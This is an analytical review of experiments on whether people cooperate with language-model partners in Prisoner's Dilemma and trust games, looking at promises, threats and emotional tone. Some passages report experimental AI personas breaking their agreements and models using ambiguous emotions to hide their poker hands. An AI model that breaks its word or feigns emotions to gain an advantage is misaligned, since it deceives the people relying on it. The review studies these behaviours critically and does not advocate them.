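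The appendix can be used to check the earlier explanation for the 30.7-point drop in cooperation after talk of forgiveness, which was that such talk mostly follows a breakdown. Of the 180 turns that mentioned forgiveness, 138 came after a breakdown, and speakers cooperated after 49.3% of those. They cooperated after about 37 of the other 42, or 88%, almost the same as the 89.0% for turns that didn't mention forgiveness. The AI wrote about 159 of the 180 turns, so the drop mostly reflects an AI that was punishing someone and explaining how they could make up.

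Talk about trust and reliability may follow the same pattern. It was associated with less cooperation in all three groups, and people are more likely to ask whether they can trust each other when they already have doubts. But the figure for humans comes from only 21 turns, and Anwar and Georgalos did not test this theme.

A more basic limitation for someone designing an AI is that these figures relate a speaker's words to that speaker's own next choice. They must include the AI's choices, because the pre-play average of 94.4% is higher than the 91.5% of opening rounds in which participants cooperated. The figures can show whether speakers who promise also tend to cooperate, but not whether a promise from the AI makes the person cooperate.

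Matching the AI's words to the participant's next choice wouldn't solve this, because the AI made both a commitment and a threat in almost every turn before play. Of its 487 pre-play turns, only about 12 lacked a commitment and about 22 lacked a threat. To find out how its threats affect people, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some participants to an AI that makes none.

### Do people keep their promises but not their threats?

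One of the paper's main findings is that participants keep their promises to cooperate but carry out only about half of their threats to punish. The data behind this finding are mostly about the AI rather than people.

The figure for threats comes from the group that talked with the AI before every round. In 108 cases, a speaker made a threat just after the partner defected, and the speaker then defected in half of them. The AI made about 544 of the group's 558 threats, and people made about 14. Even if all 14 human threats were among the 108 cases, the AI's rate of defecting after such a threat would be between 43% and 57%, but the rate for people could be almost anything.

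The count may not capture whether the AI carried out its threats. Suppose you defect in round 3. Before round 4, the AI writes, "I'll cooperate now, but if you defect again, I'll defect too," and then cooperates. The count would show a threat, a recent defection and no punishment. But the AI threatened to punish only your next defection, which hasn't happened yet, so it hasn't broken its word.

People in this group left most of the AI's defections unpunished. They had threatened punishment in only 1.6% of their turns, so this was mostly leniency rather than a failure to carry out threats.

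The evidence that speakers keep their promises has the same problem. When their partner hadn't just defected, speakers who made a conditional offer cooperated 94.3% of the time with pre-play talk and 98.1% of the time with talk before every round. But the AI made about 418 of the 441 offers in pre-play talk. People who could talk with the AI before every round stated a rule for playing the game in only 26 turns, and they followed it in the next round 22 times.

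People made about 190 commitments to the AI before play, and they defected in about 43 of the 504 opening rounds. Even if all of those defections broke a promise, people would still have kept about 77% of their promises in the first round. So people seem to keep most of the promises they make to an AI, at least at the start of a game. It is less clear whether promising affected their choice, since people who promised nothing must have cooperated at least about 86% of the time.

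### How a finding about emotional talk changed

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people's conversations with an AI were more transactional than conversations between humans, with fewer emotional and social messages. In October, they reported that the same AI conversations contained no less social and emotional talk than conversations between humans.

The researchers had originally planned to code messages using the categories from Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, but two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, disagreed too often when applying them. For the March version, the researchers had the models group the messages and settle on five themes, and counted a theme only when both models found it. By October, they had replaced Dvorak and Fehrler's human pairs with their own, written the twelve-theme codebook, and switched from counting single messages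 to whole turns.

| Social or emotional talk by people | To another person | To the AI |
|---|---|---|
| March, pre-play (share of messages) | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| March, every round (share of messages) | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| October, pre-play (share of turns) | no such group | 17.7% |
| October, every round (share of turns) | 8.9% | 19.1% |

The reversal is smaller than the two conclusions suggest. In the March experiment, people were less social with the AI than with other people when they could talk only before play began, but there was practically no difference when they could talk before every round. The October experiment had no human pairs who talked only before play, so it can't show whether the March difference was real.

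The October figures don't show that people are warmer towards machines, either. A turn counts as social if any message in it is social, and people had longer to write to the AI. The two human coders also had trouble agreeing on which turns were social.

The March version included a second, looser count, in which only one model had to identify a theme. It put social talk between people before play at 7.7%, which is impossible because the stricter count, which required both models to agree, was 16.5%. The looser figures are identical to those for people talking with the AI, so the columns are probably mislabeled.

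These choices about measurement affected the practical advice. In March, Anwar and Georgalos suggested that designers might need to make AI more emotionally responsive to close the gap with human cooperation. In October, they wrote that cooperation had not required emotional language. They had not varied how emotional the AI was, so they had not tested either claim.

Researchers could avoid some of this by choosing the codebook and the unit of counting before they see the conversations. They also need to give each group the same amount of time to talk and to report the AI's turns separately from people's. Most importantly, a claim about how people talk to machines needs a human comparison group with the same timing. Anwar and Georgalos have that for only one of their two kinds of talk.

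### Why a person's own promise might matter

Anwar and Georgalos's data provide little support for the idea that talk increases cooperation through commitments, but experiments with humans provide better evidence for it.

*Communication, commitment, and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland, 1994) compared this idea with a rival one, that discussion makes people identify with their group. In an experiment with 441 female undergraduates, the researchers varied whether groups could talk and how much a cooperative act helped the group. If discussion works by making people care about the group, it should have a larger effect when cooperating helps the group more. The effect was no larger, which fits the idea that people were honouring commitments. The researchers also found more direct evidence that group members made commitments and kept them.

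To test how much promises matter, He and colleagues banned them for some pairs. Some pairs could talk freely for two minutes before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Others could talk for just as long but could not say anything that their later choice could turn into a lie, such as "I'll cooperate". People cooperated 21% of the time without meeting beforehand, 43% after talk without promises and 77% after free talk.

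So 34 of the 56 points gained from conversation depended on the freedom to make promises. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation in a transcript, because the experimenters decided who could promise. Promises helped partly by letting people judge whether their partner was cooperative, and He and colleagues attribute only about 26% of the total gain to people feeling bound by what they had said.

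*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied promises in a one-shot trust game. Player A can walk away, which gives both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or cooperate, which gives B $10 and A a five-in-six chance of $12, worth $10 on average. When B could send A a written message first, the share of Bs who chose to cooperate rose from 44% to 67%.

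Bs who made a promise cooperated 79% of the time, compared with 33% of those who could have made one and didn't. (These figures include a version of the game in which walking away paid each player $7.) Part of the gap probably arises because people who already intended to cooperate were more willing to promise. Concern for reputation doesn't seem to explain the gap. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure, meant to remove worry about what onlookers might think, and found statistically indistinguishable results.

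Who wrote the message also mattered. B cooperated no more often when A could send B a message (39%) than when there were no messages (44%). People responded to the chance to give their own word, not to an appeal from the other side. If this carries over to machines, an AI's promises may matter less than the promises it draws out of people. However, B doesn't need to guess what A will do in the trust game, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma a partner's promise can change what you expect them to do.

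Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep promises to avoid the guilt of letting someone down. Suppose B believes that A expects cooperation with probability τ. A is then counting on an average of 10τ dollars, and B feels guilty in proportion to that amount if A ends up with nothing. If γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt, B cooperates when

14 − 10γτ < 10,

or when γτ is greater than 0.4. Take someone whose γ is 0.6. If they think A puts the chance of cooperation at 50%, γτ is 0.30 and they keep the money. If a promise raises A's expectation to 80%, γτ becomes 0.48 and they cooperate.

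As this account predicts, Bs who cooperated thought A expected more of them. After sending messages in the $5 game, they put A's expectation at 73% on average, while those who kept the money put it at 45%. But people who plan to cooperate may assume that others expect it, so this doesn't show that this belief caused their choice.

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated a promise from the expectation it creates. Pairs of people exchanged messages, and then a computer randomly chose one person in each pair to decide how to split some money. It also gave half of the deciders a new partner, who didn't know about the switch. The decider could read the new partner's earlier conversation to see whether someone else had promised to cooperate with that partner.

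People who had made a promise cooperated 73% of the time with the person they had made it to, but only 54% of the time with a new partner who had received the same kind of promise from someone else. They believed that both partners expected about the same from them, so a wish to avoid disappointing people can't explain the difference. People seem to care about keeping their own promises to the person they made them to.

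Someone who keeps promises only to avoid letting others down has little reason to keep one to an AI, unless they think the AI can feel let down. A dislike of breaking their word might still lead people to keep it, but only if they think they can owe an AI something. Vanberg's experiment involved only humans, so it did not test whether people see an AI this way.

Promises don't always increase cooperation between humans, either. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free-form messages in a trust game with a single ready-made promise that players could send or not. People behaved much as they did when they couldn't communicate. The abstract of *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports that strangers playing an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated less when they could publicly commit to their actions.

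The failure of the ready-made promise is some evidence against the idea that a clear proposal matters more than a fluent conversation. S# used stock sentences to get people to cooperate, but it played repeated games, in which people could see whether its moves matched its messages. In a one-shot trust game, a player has to decide whether to believe the promise before seeing how the other player behaves.

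## Does the AI have to keep its word?

An AI loses nothing by making a promise, so people have reason to judge it by what it does next. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperated more with an AI that broke about one promise in ten than with one that always kept its promises. It is much less clear that the broken promises caused the difference.

### Three personas in a one-shot game

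Wang and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024 with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. The main results come from the 576 who knew from the start whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". These students formed four groups of 144. One group played with each other, and the other three played with OpenAI's GPT-4, which had a cooperative, fair or selfish persona.

Everyone played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each time, so every round was a one-shot game. Before each choice, partners sent each other two messages. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10.

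Suppose you think your partner will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then costs you

10p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 20p

points compared with defecting. Trusting your partner brings this cost down from 30 points to 10, but never to zero. The 10 points were worth only 0.6 yuan, or less than ten US cents.

The three personas differed only in a short description of their character. They had the same rules, the same steps for thinking through the payoffs and the same limit of 20 words per message. The cooperative persona was told to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own, to care about its partner's feelings, and to assist rather than compete. The selfish persona cared only about its own payoff. The fair persona also aimed to maximise its own payoff and put its own interests first, but it valued fairness and its partner's feelings and earnings.

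None of the instructions told the AI to make, keep or break promises.

### How people treated each persona

| | Human partner | Fair AI | Cooperative AI | Selfish AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that ended in an agreement to cooperate | 75.5% | 87.5% | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| Agreements the partner broke | 45.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 71.7% |
| Agreements the participant broke | 45.2% | 56.8% | 68.2% | 79.2% |
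| Participants' cooperation compared with human pairs | – | −3.8 points | −16.9 points | −26.5 points |
| Participants' own cooperation rate (range worked out from the rows above) | 43–54% | 39–50% | 26–37% | 17–28% |

The ranges in the bottom row are calculated from two limits and the differences between the groups. Participants agreed to cooperate with the selfish AI in 79.7% of rounds and kept 20.8% of those agreements, so they cooperated in at least 17% of all rounds. With the fair AI, they kept an agreement in 38% of all rounds and made no agreement in 12.5%, so they cooperated in at most about 50%.

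All three personas were good at getting people to agree to cooperate, but most people then defected. The cooperative AI never broke an agreement, yet people broke 68.2% of their agreements with it. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less than people in human pairs did (d = −0.52).

In this game, breaking promises seemed to reduce cooperation, but whether the partner was human mattered more. The selfish AI made agreements about as often as the cooperative AI but broke most of them, while the cooperative AI broke none. People cooperated with the selfish AI 9.7 points less, which is a small difference given how differently the two behaved. Human partners broke 45.2% of their agreements and still received 16.9 points more cooperation than the cooperative AI.

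### Did the fair persona remove the machine penalty?

People cooperated with the fair AI 3.8 points less than with humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the fair AI overcame the machine penalty, but their confidence interval runs from about 5 points more cooperation with the AI to 13 points less. A penalty of 13 points would be as large as the one *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* cites for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

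People also broke 56.8% of their agreements with the fair AI, compared with 45.2% in human pairs, although the AI broke far fewer of its own. The AI made up for this partly by reaching more agreements. The machine penalty still existed if it means treating a promise to a machine as less binding.

Another problem is that Wang and colleagues tested the fair persona in Xi'an, but the human pairs and the cooperative and selfish personas in Kunming. One of the two fair sessions also had an unusual group of students, whose average age was 25 and 78% of whom were women. Students weren't randomly assigned to personas, so differences between the groups could explain part of the 13.1-point gap between the fair and cooperative personas. Comparisons between the human pairs and the cooperative and selfish personas are more reliable because all three groups played in Kunming.

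The other 576 participants knew only that their partners might be humans or machines. Among them, the fair AI's lead over the cooperative AI shrank to 4.1 points, which is not statistically significant. The cooperative AI trailed human pairs by 6.3 points, down from 16.9. That difference is still significant in one of the paper's tests, but not in another that adjusts for comparing all four groups. The personas ranked the same in both halves of the experiment, but the paper's surprising result was much weaker in the second half.

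### Did people cooperate because they thought others would?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair AI succeeded by making cooperation seem normal. After the last round, they asked participants to estimate how often other people in their group had cooperated, and paid a bonus for correct answers. People who had played with the fair AI gave the highest estimates. In a statistical model that also included people's ratings of the AI and its messages, these estimates were the strongest predictor of how much someone had cooperated, followed by perceived intelligence and then perceived fairness.

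However, participants in the AI groups had seen only the AI's moves and their own, never another participant's. Someone who had cooperated in most rounds may have assumed that others did too, so cooperation may have caused the belief rather than resulted from it.

People's estimates of how common cooperation was also do not explain why they cooperated less with the cooperative AI than with humans. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, an earlier version of the paper, report that the estimates did not differ significantly between these two groups (p = 0.58). Actual cooperation was 16.9 points lower with the AI.

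Once the model accounts for the estimates and the ratings, no clear difference remains between the fair and cooperative personas. This is consistent with beliefs about others causing people to cooperate, but also with people inferring those beliefs from their own behaviour.

### The best-rated messages did not bring the most cooperation

Participants also rated their partners and the messages they received, on a scale from −3 to 3. These are some of the averages:

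| | Human partner | Fair AI | Cooperative AI | Selfish AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | −0.59 | 1.45 | 2.42 | −1.42 |
| Fair | −0.60 | 1.38 | 1.96 | −1.01 |
| Intelligent | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.61 |
| Able to act and take responsibility | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.35 | −0.25 |
| Clear messages | 1.32 | 1.76 | 2.49 | 1.08 |
| Courteous messages | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.54 | 1.47 |
| Concise messages | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.62 | 0.99 |

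People took advantage of the cooperative AI even though they thought it was trustworthy, fair, clear and polite. They rated it better than the fair AI on all seven measures of message quality, so finding its messages unclear or rude wasn't what held back their cooperation.

Participants rated the cooperative AI lowest on intelligence. Perhaps people cooperate less with a partner they consider naive. But they gave these ratings after playing, and someone who has just cheated an AI in ten rounds without consequences may well conclude that it isn't very intelligent.

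When people knew the AI was a machine, conciseness was the only measure of message quality that was significantly related to their cooperation with it. People who rated the AI's messages as more concise cooperated slightly less, if their other ratings were the same (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03).

This is hardly evidence that longer messages help, either. The AI's messages were all supposed to be 20 words or fewer, and conciseness was rated rather than measured by word count. Among participants who didn't know what their partner was, the relationship with the AI's conciseness was slightly positive but not significant. In human pairs under the same conditions, it was clearly positive.

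The model's margins of error are also too narrow, because it treats a participant's ten choices as independent once it has accounted for the ratings, although people tend to be consistent from round to round. Going by the figures in the paper's supplement, the remaining variation is about 3.4 times what the model assumes, so the margins of error should be about 1.8 times as wide. With that correction, beliefs about other people and perceived intelligence still significantly predict cooperation with the AI, but conciseness and perceived fairness do not.

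### Does an occasional broken promise help?

Wang and colleagues also compared how often each participant's AI partners broke their promises with how often the participant cooperated. They report that occasional promise-breaking is associated with the highest cooperation, as their fitted curve rises at first, then falls as broken promises become more common. They suggest that people may treat the fair AI more like another person because it will cooperate but will withdraw if it predicts that it will be cheated, as people often do.

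The fair AI, though, broke 9.6% of its agreements, while the humans in the experiment broke 45.2% of theirs. The selfish AI's rate of 71.7% was closer to the human rate. If people responded to how closely the AI's promise-breaking matched humans', the selfish persona should have done best.

The shape of the curve depends heavily on combining the three personas. Everyone who played with the cooperative AI saw almost no broken promises, but they cooperated less than people who played with the fair AI, most of whom saw few broken promises. This difference alone would make the curve rise at the start. But the two personas also wrote different messages and played with students in different cities, and either could explain the difference in cooperation.

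Even taken at face value, the rise is small. If the model has the usual logistic form, its published coefficients imply that cooperation peaks when the AI breaks about 18% of its promises. If 30% of people cooperated with an AI that broke none, the model would predict that about 35% would cooperate at the peak. The gap between the fair and cooperative personas was 13.1 points, so most of that gap must have another explanation.

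The initial rise may not be real. The curve comes from the same kind of model as the ratings curve, but with fewer variables to account for differences between people, so its margins of error are probably too narrow by at least as much as those for the ratings. If so, chance could easily produce a rise of this size.

People's behavior may also have affected whether the AI kept its word. The AI had instructions to review earlier rounds before each choice and consider whether to trust its new partner. Experts who read the fair AI's reasoning judged that it broke promises mostly to avoid risk or an unequal result. It may have become cautious after people cheated it, or because something in a message seemed suspicious.

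A better test would compare only people who played with the fair AI, to see whether those it never let down cooperated less than the others. If it broke its agreements at random, about four in ten of these people would never have been let down. The first round would also help, because nobody had yet seen the AI make a choice. If the fair AI already had its full lead then, the messages or the students must have been responsible. If the lead appeared only later, the AI's conduct would be a more likely explanation.

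To find out whether broken promises themselves help, researchers would need to randomise them. They could give everyone the same messages and have a computer decide at random whether the AI breaks none, a tenth or a fifth of its promises. The published version of the paper states that its findings are correlations, not causal effects. Designers therefore have no good reason yet to build an AI that lies occasionally.

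### Taking advantage of a well-meaning machine

The cooperative AI's poor result is easier to explain than the fair AI's good one. According to the paper's 2024 version, people often exploited the cooperative AI's altruism. Earlier experiments without conversation had found the same behaviour.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with one-shot games. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same game, so it was neither kinder nor less reliable than a human partner. One of the experiments, a Prisoner's Dilemma, produced the 13-point machine penalty.

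Their trust game shows exploitation more clearly. The first player could end the game, which gave each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then share, for 70 points each, or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing. 75% of second players shared when a human had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had.

The second players already knew that the AI had cooperated, so they had no reason to doubt that it would keep its word. Most had also expected it to cooperate (83%, compared with 79% for human partners). More reassuring messages could therefore hardly have helped.

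People cooperated with the AI when exploiting it brought no benefit. In another game, two cooperators earned 100 points each, while a defector always earned 50. People cooperated with humans 86% of the time and with AIs 80% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that people were more willing to exploit an AI than a human when they stood to gain, rather than reluctant to cooperate with machines in general.

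Karpus and colleagues found that people felt less guilty about exploiting a kind AI than a kind human. They suggest that people may not see an AI's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves something in return, because the AI is only doing what its designers made it do. If so, an AI's cooperation might look more like a choice when it is also ready to defect, which would help explain the fair persona's success. But participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment rated the cooperative AI highest for being able to act and take responsibility, so they don't seem to have seen it as a mere mechanism.

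This behaviour also varies between countries. The 2021 participants lived in the United States. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game with 600 people in Japan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. In the trust game, 66% shared with a human and 56% with an AI. That 10-point gap was much smaller than the 41-point gap in the United States. It was not statistically significant, but there may still be a real difference.

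Guilt differed in the same way. People in Japan who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. This is consistent with guilt making people cooperate, but doesn't prove it. Results about how people treat a well-meaning AI may therefore not carry over from one country to another. The comparison didn't include China, and Wang and colleagues' participants, unlike these participants, talked to the AI.

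### Does it matter whether the partners meet again?

A reliable AI did much better in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment than in Wang and colleagues' game. People who could talk with GPT-5.2 in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment cooperated in about 84% of rounds. The obvious difference is that these people played repeated games, in which the AI could retaliate. In Wang and colleagues' game, people who cheated the AI moved on to a new partner.

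GPT-5.2 kept its promises without letting people take advantage of it, whereas the cooperative persona cooperated whatever its earlier partners had done. Anwar and Georgalos found that Tit-for-Tat best described GPT-5.2's play, whether or not people could talk with it.

Human pairs cooperated in 76.3% of rounds in the repeated game but in 43–54% of rounds in the one-shot game, so part of the difference between the experiments has nothing to do with AI.

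Repetition probably explains much of GPT-5.2's success, but no experiment has tested the same talking AI in both kinds of game with randomly assigned participants. The two experiments also differed in their models, countries and message limits.

Repetition can't explain why the fair persona did better than the cooperative one, since both played one-shot games. A selfish player also had slightly less reason to cooperate with the fair AI. Because the fair AI broke 9.6% of its agreements, a player who cooperated after an agreement gave up about 11.9 points on average, compared with 10 with the cooperative AI.

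One possibility is that participants felt as if they were playing a single opponent. They knew that each of their ten AI partners was new, but all ten were copies of the same program. They might have taken an occasional defection as a warning, or concluded that cheating was safe if they never saw one. If so, they were treating the one-shot games a little like a repeated game. Wang and colleagues didn't ask about this, but they suggest that future studies ask participants what they expect their partner to do in each round.

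The kind of game also limits how an AI can protect itself. In a one-shot game where both players choose at once, an AI that has promised to cooperate can avoid being cheated only by breaking its promise. In a repeated game, it can say in advance that it will cooperate until its partner defects, so it can punish a defection and still keep its word.

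## Does emotional talk work better than rational or strategic talk?

Nobody knows yet, because no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to a language model that spoke emotionally, rationally or strategically, kept everything else the same, and measured how much they cooperated with it in a social dilemma. The closest attempt seems to have changed people's emotions along with the AI's. Other researchers have randomised tone or something like it, but in negotiations, teamwork or messages between people.

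An AI doesn't need much emotional talk to get people to cooperate, at least in a repeated game. Anwar and Georgalos found that people cooperated in about 84% of rounds after talking with GPT-5.2, which said something social or emotional in fewer than one in ten of its turns. A warmer AI might have led to more cooperation or less.

### What each tone could change

An emotional message may persuade you that your partner means well, or it may make you care how your partner does. In a one-shot game, trust is not enough without some care. Take Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs, and suppose you value each point your partner earns as much as α points of your own. If you think your partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is the better choice when

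p(30α − 7) + (1 − p)(20α − 17) > 0.

If you don't care about your partner at all, α is 0 and the left side is negative for every p, so you defect however much you trust them. The same is true if α is 0.2. If α is 0.3, you cooperate if you think your partner is at least 85% likely to cooperate too. A message that makes you care slightly more can therefore change your choice if you also trust your partner.

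Both parts are harder for an AI. It can't spend its points, so people have little reason to care how many it gets, and the Americans in Karpus and colleagues' experiments felt little guilt about exploiting one. An AI can also write a warm message regardless of what it is about to do. In *B3Emo* (Stepin, Mozikov and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played several games. In a simplified form of poker, the models did best when they used ambiguous emotions to hide their cards.

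People may also discount feelings they know come from a machine. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI created more closeness than humans did, but only when it was labelled as human. People who do feel close to an AI may still not give up money for it.

An AI using rational talk can point out that both players do better if both cooperate. In a one-shot game, though, a full explanation of the payoffs would also give its partner a reason to defect. In a repeated game, the full calculation can favour cooperation, so rational talk should help more there, mostly with people who haven't already worked this out.

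Strategic talk makes defecting look likely to leave people worse off. The threat "If you defect, so will I from then on" can't be carried out in a game with no later rounds. In a repeated game, it can influence people whom warmth wouldn't, such as someone who trusts the AI completely and plans to take advantage of it.

On this reasoning, emotional talk should matter most in one-shot games and strategic talk in repeated ones. GPT-5.2's success in a repeated game fits the second prediction, but it nearly always combined threats with promises, so the threats may not have caused that success.

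The evidence from one-shot games is mixed. In Niszczota and colleagues' game, talking increased cooperation with a language model. Feeling could have contributed to this, but threats of later punishment couldn't, since there were no later rounds. In Wang and colleagues' games, however, the persona with the most courteous messages received less cooperation than the fair persona.

### The closest experiment

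Mozikov, Orekhov and colleagues, in *HL-EAI*, come closest to testing emotional tone. Thirty people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4o under three conditions called neutral, anger–anger and happiness–happiness. They played five games in each condition, on separate days.

Cooperation collapsed quickly in the anger condition and lasted in the happiness condition, which also had the highest joint cooperation rate. In the neutral condition, cooperation started at a moderate level and gradually declined. The researchers conclude that positive emotion is an easy and reproducible way to keep people and AI cooperating.

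The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the person's own mood could have produced the result. The system is designed to elicit emotions in people as well as to express the model's, and the names of the conditions suggest that both the person and the AI were meant to be angry or happy. The poster that presents the experiment gives no cooperation rates, and estimates from thirty participants are unlikely to be precise.

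Another problem is that the instructions *HL-EAI* uses to give a model an emotion can change how the model plays as well as how it writes. *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT* (2024) studied this effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using four games. If an angry GPT-4o defects more, people will defect more in response, even if they ignore its tone, and both changes would lower the joint cooperation rate.

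*B3Emo* also reports that, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, emotionally attuned models playing with humans cooperated about twice as much as standard models playing with each other. This result measures the models' cooperation, not the people's. The two groups of models also differed in both partner and emotional setting, so the comparison can't show how much emotion contributed.

Tuloisela (2024), in a thesis reviewing experiments on strategic interaction with AI, concludes that emotional expressions can get people to cooperate with an AI even when no human receives its earnings. Robots that displayed sadness or anger have had less influence, and people's cooperation depended mainly on how cooperative those people were to begin with.

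Results may be mixed partly because the same emotion can mean opposite things. If an AI says it is delighted after both players cooperate, you might expect it to cooperate again, but if it says so after cheating you, you should expect it to cheat you again. An experiment that makes an AI cheerful all the time combines these two messages.

### Warmth and toughness in negotiations

Negotiation research has tested tone more directly, but a negotiation differs from a social dilemma. Both negotiators usually lose if they fail to agree, and they can see the terms before accepting them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can agree to cooperate and then defect.

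Jeong (2017) had 196 people bargain in pairs over the sale of an item and randomly assigned the buyers to be warm or tough. All buyers made the same opening offer, but the warm ones paid 15% more. Sellers made more aggressive counter-offers to them and won more concessions from them as the bargaining went on.

This looks much like the way people took advantage of the cooperative AI in Wang and colleagues' experiment. It is better evidence about tone, because Jeong randomised the style and fixed the first offer. But the buyers made their own decisions after the first offer, and someone told to be warm may also give in more easily, so sellers may have been responding to those concessions as well as to the friendly wording.

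Warmth did better in a large competition between AI negotiators. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people wrote instructions for 451 AI agents, which held 180,098 negotiations with each other over a table, a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

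Warmer agents reached more deals, earned more and left their counterparts more satisfied. They also asked more questions and expressed more gratitude. In the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warmer agents earned fewer points, while more dominant agents earned more.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and earns 50 points from each deal, while a cold one reaches a deal in 70% and earns 60. The warm agent averages more points per negotiation (45 versus 42) because it reaches more deals, even though it earns less from each.

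The lower earnings per deal don't prove that warmth leads an agent to accept bad terms. A warm agent may also reach deals in difficult negotiations that a cold one would abandon, and these would lower its average even if warmth didn't reduce its earnings on any other deal.

Vaccaro and colleagues also did not randomise warmth. People who wrote warm instructions may have written instructions that were better in other ways, for example by telling the agent to find out what the other side wanted. The number of negotiations doesn't solve this problem, because the differences in warmth come from only 451 agents.

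The counterparts were also language models. Their satisfaction ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with human ratings, so one set accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. This is some reason to think people would like the warm agents too, but it doesn't show whether people would concede more to these agents or exploit them.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however coldly the other behaves. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment can't walk away, so if warmth works mainly by stopping people from leaving, it may do little there. It could still help two players cooperate again after a defection, when each must decide whether to give the other another chance.

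### Working with an agreeable AI

Ju and Aral studied teamwork with AI in two large experiments in which each team wrote advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Because team members shared a goal and had little to gain by betraying each other, the experiments didn't test whether people would resist a temptation to cheat.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or an AI agent. Communication with the AI included 25% more messages about the work and 18% fewer interpersonal ones. People working with AI also sent 62% more messages overall.

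These three figures are hard to reconcile if they are all counts, because the total rose much more than either type of message. The 25% and 18% may instead be changes in each type's share of messages. If so, people sent about a third more interpersonal messages to an AI than to a human (1.62 × 0.82), and these made up a smaller share only because task messages roughly doubled (1.62 × 1.25).

Among teams with an AI, those that talked more about the task produced better advertisements, and those with more interpersonal talk produced worse ones. This is only a correlation, because the experiment randomised who people worked with, not how either partner talked. A team whose work was going badly may have had more reason to apologise, complain or offer reassurance.

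Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, randomised the AI's manner. They paired 1,258 people with agents instructed to show high or low levels of five personality traits, including agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth. Each pair worked on an advertisement for 40 minutes, and both partners could talk and edit it. Afterwards, the participants answered 35 questions about aspects of the teamwork such as mutual support, effort and communication.

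The researchers looked for combinations of human and AI personality that improved teamwork, but none had a statistically significant effect after they corrected for running many tests. The largest effects on mutual support, effort and cohesion were about 0.2 standard deviations, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably. Matching an AI's personality to its user's might still help modestly, but this experiment provides no good evidence that it does.

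Working with an agreeable AI lowered the scores of conscientious people's advertisements by 0.29 standard deviations. According to a language model's labels of the chats, the AI in this pairing questioned its partner slightly less and followed directions slightly more. The same was true in the two other most harmful pairings, both of which involved a conscientious AI.

This is a warning for any test of tone. The agreeable agents behaved differently as well as phrasing things differently, and their behavior may be why the advertisements were worse. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an AI instructed to be agreeable might tolerate more defections, which would encourage people to exploit it even if they liked the way it talked.

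### When AI changes the tone between people

An AI can also affect cooperation between people by helping them rewrite their messages to each other. In *AI-Based Writing Assistants for Emotional Tone*, Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026) asked 1,532 people to imagine negotiating the price of a bicycle repair and to write a message to the shop. A writing assistant then advised them to sound friendlier or more assertive, and slightly under half revised their message.

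In a further study, 408 other people read messages from the shop's point of view, without knowing that an assistant had been involved. Different people read the original and revised versions of each message and rated them on nine-point scales.

Friendlier revisions improved readers' impressions of the customer from about 3.8 to 4.6. More assertive revisions made readers less willing to make concessions. Their willingness fell from 5.2 to 4.7 when the advice was tailored to the original message, and from 5.2 to 4.2 when everyone received the same kind of advice. The untailored advice, which produced the larger drop, had also made the messages sound more negative.

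The researchers had expected the opposite. They cite earlier experiments in which people conceded more to negotiators who expressed anger, apparently because anger made them seem tough, and other researchers have seen the same pattern with computer characters. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that toughness works only if the reader treats it as information about what the writer will accept. It can backfire if the reader finds it inappropriate and takes offence.

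Anger is hard to classify as emotional or strategic talk because it can work as both a feeling and a threat. The assertive revisions may have added demands as well as changing the tone. The readers were only imagining the negotiation, so they lost nothing by saying they would concede. The main analysis didn't examine whether the friendlier revisions made readers more willing to concede, which would have been the closest measure of cooperation.

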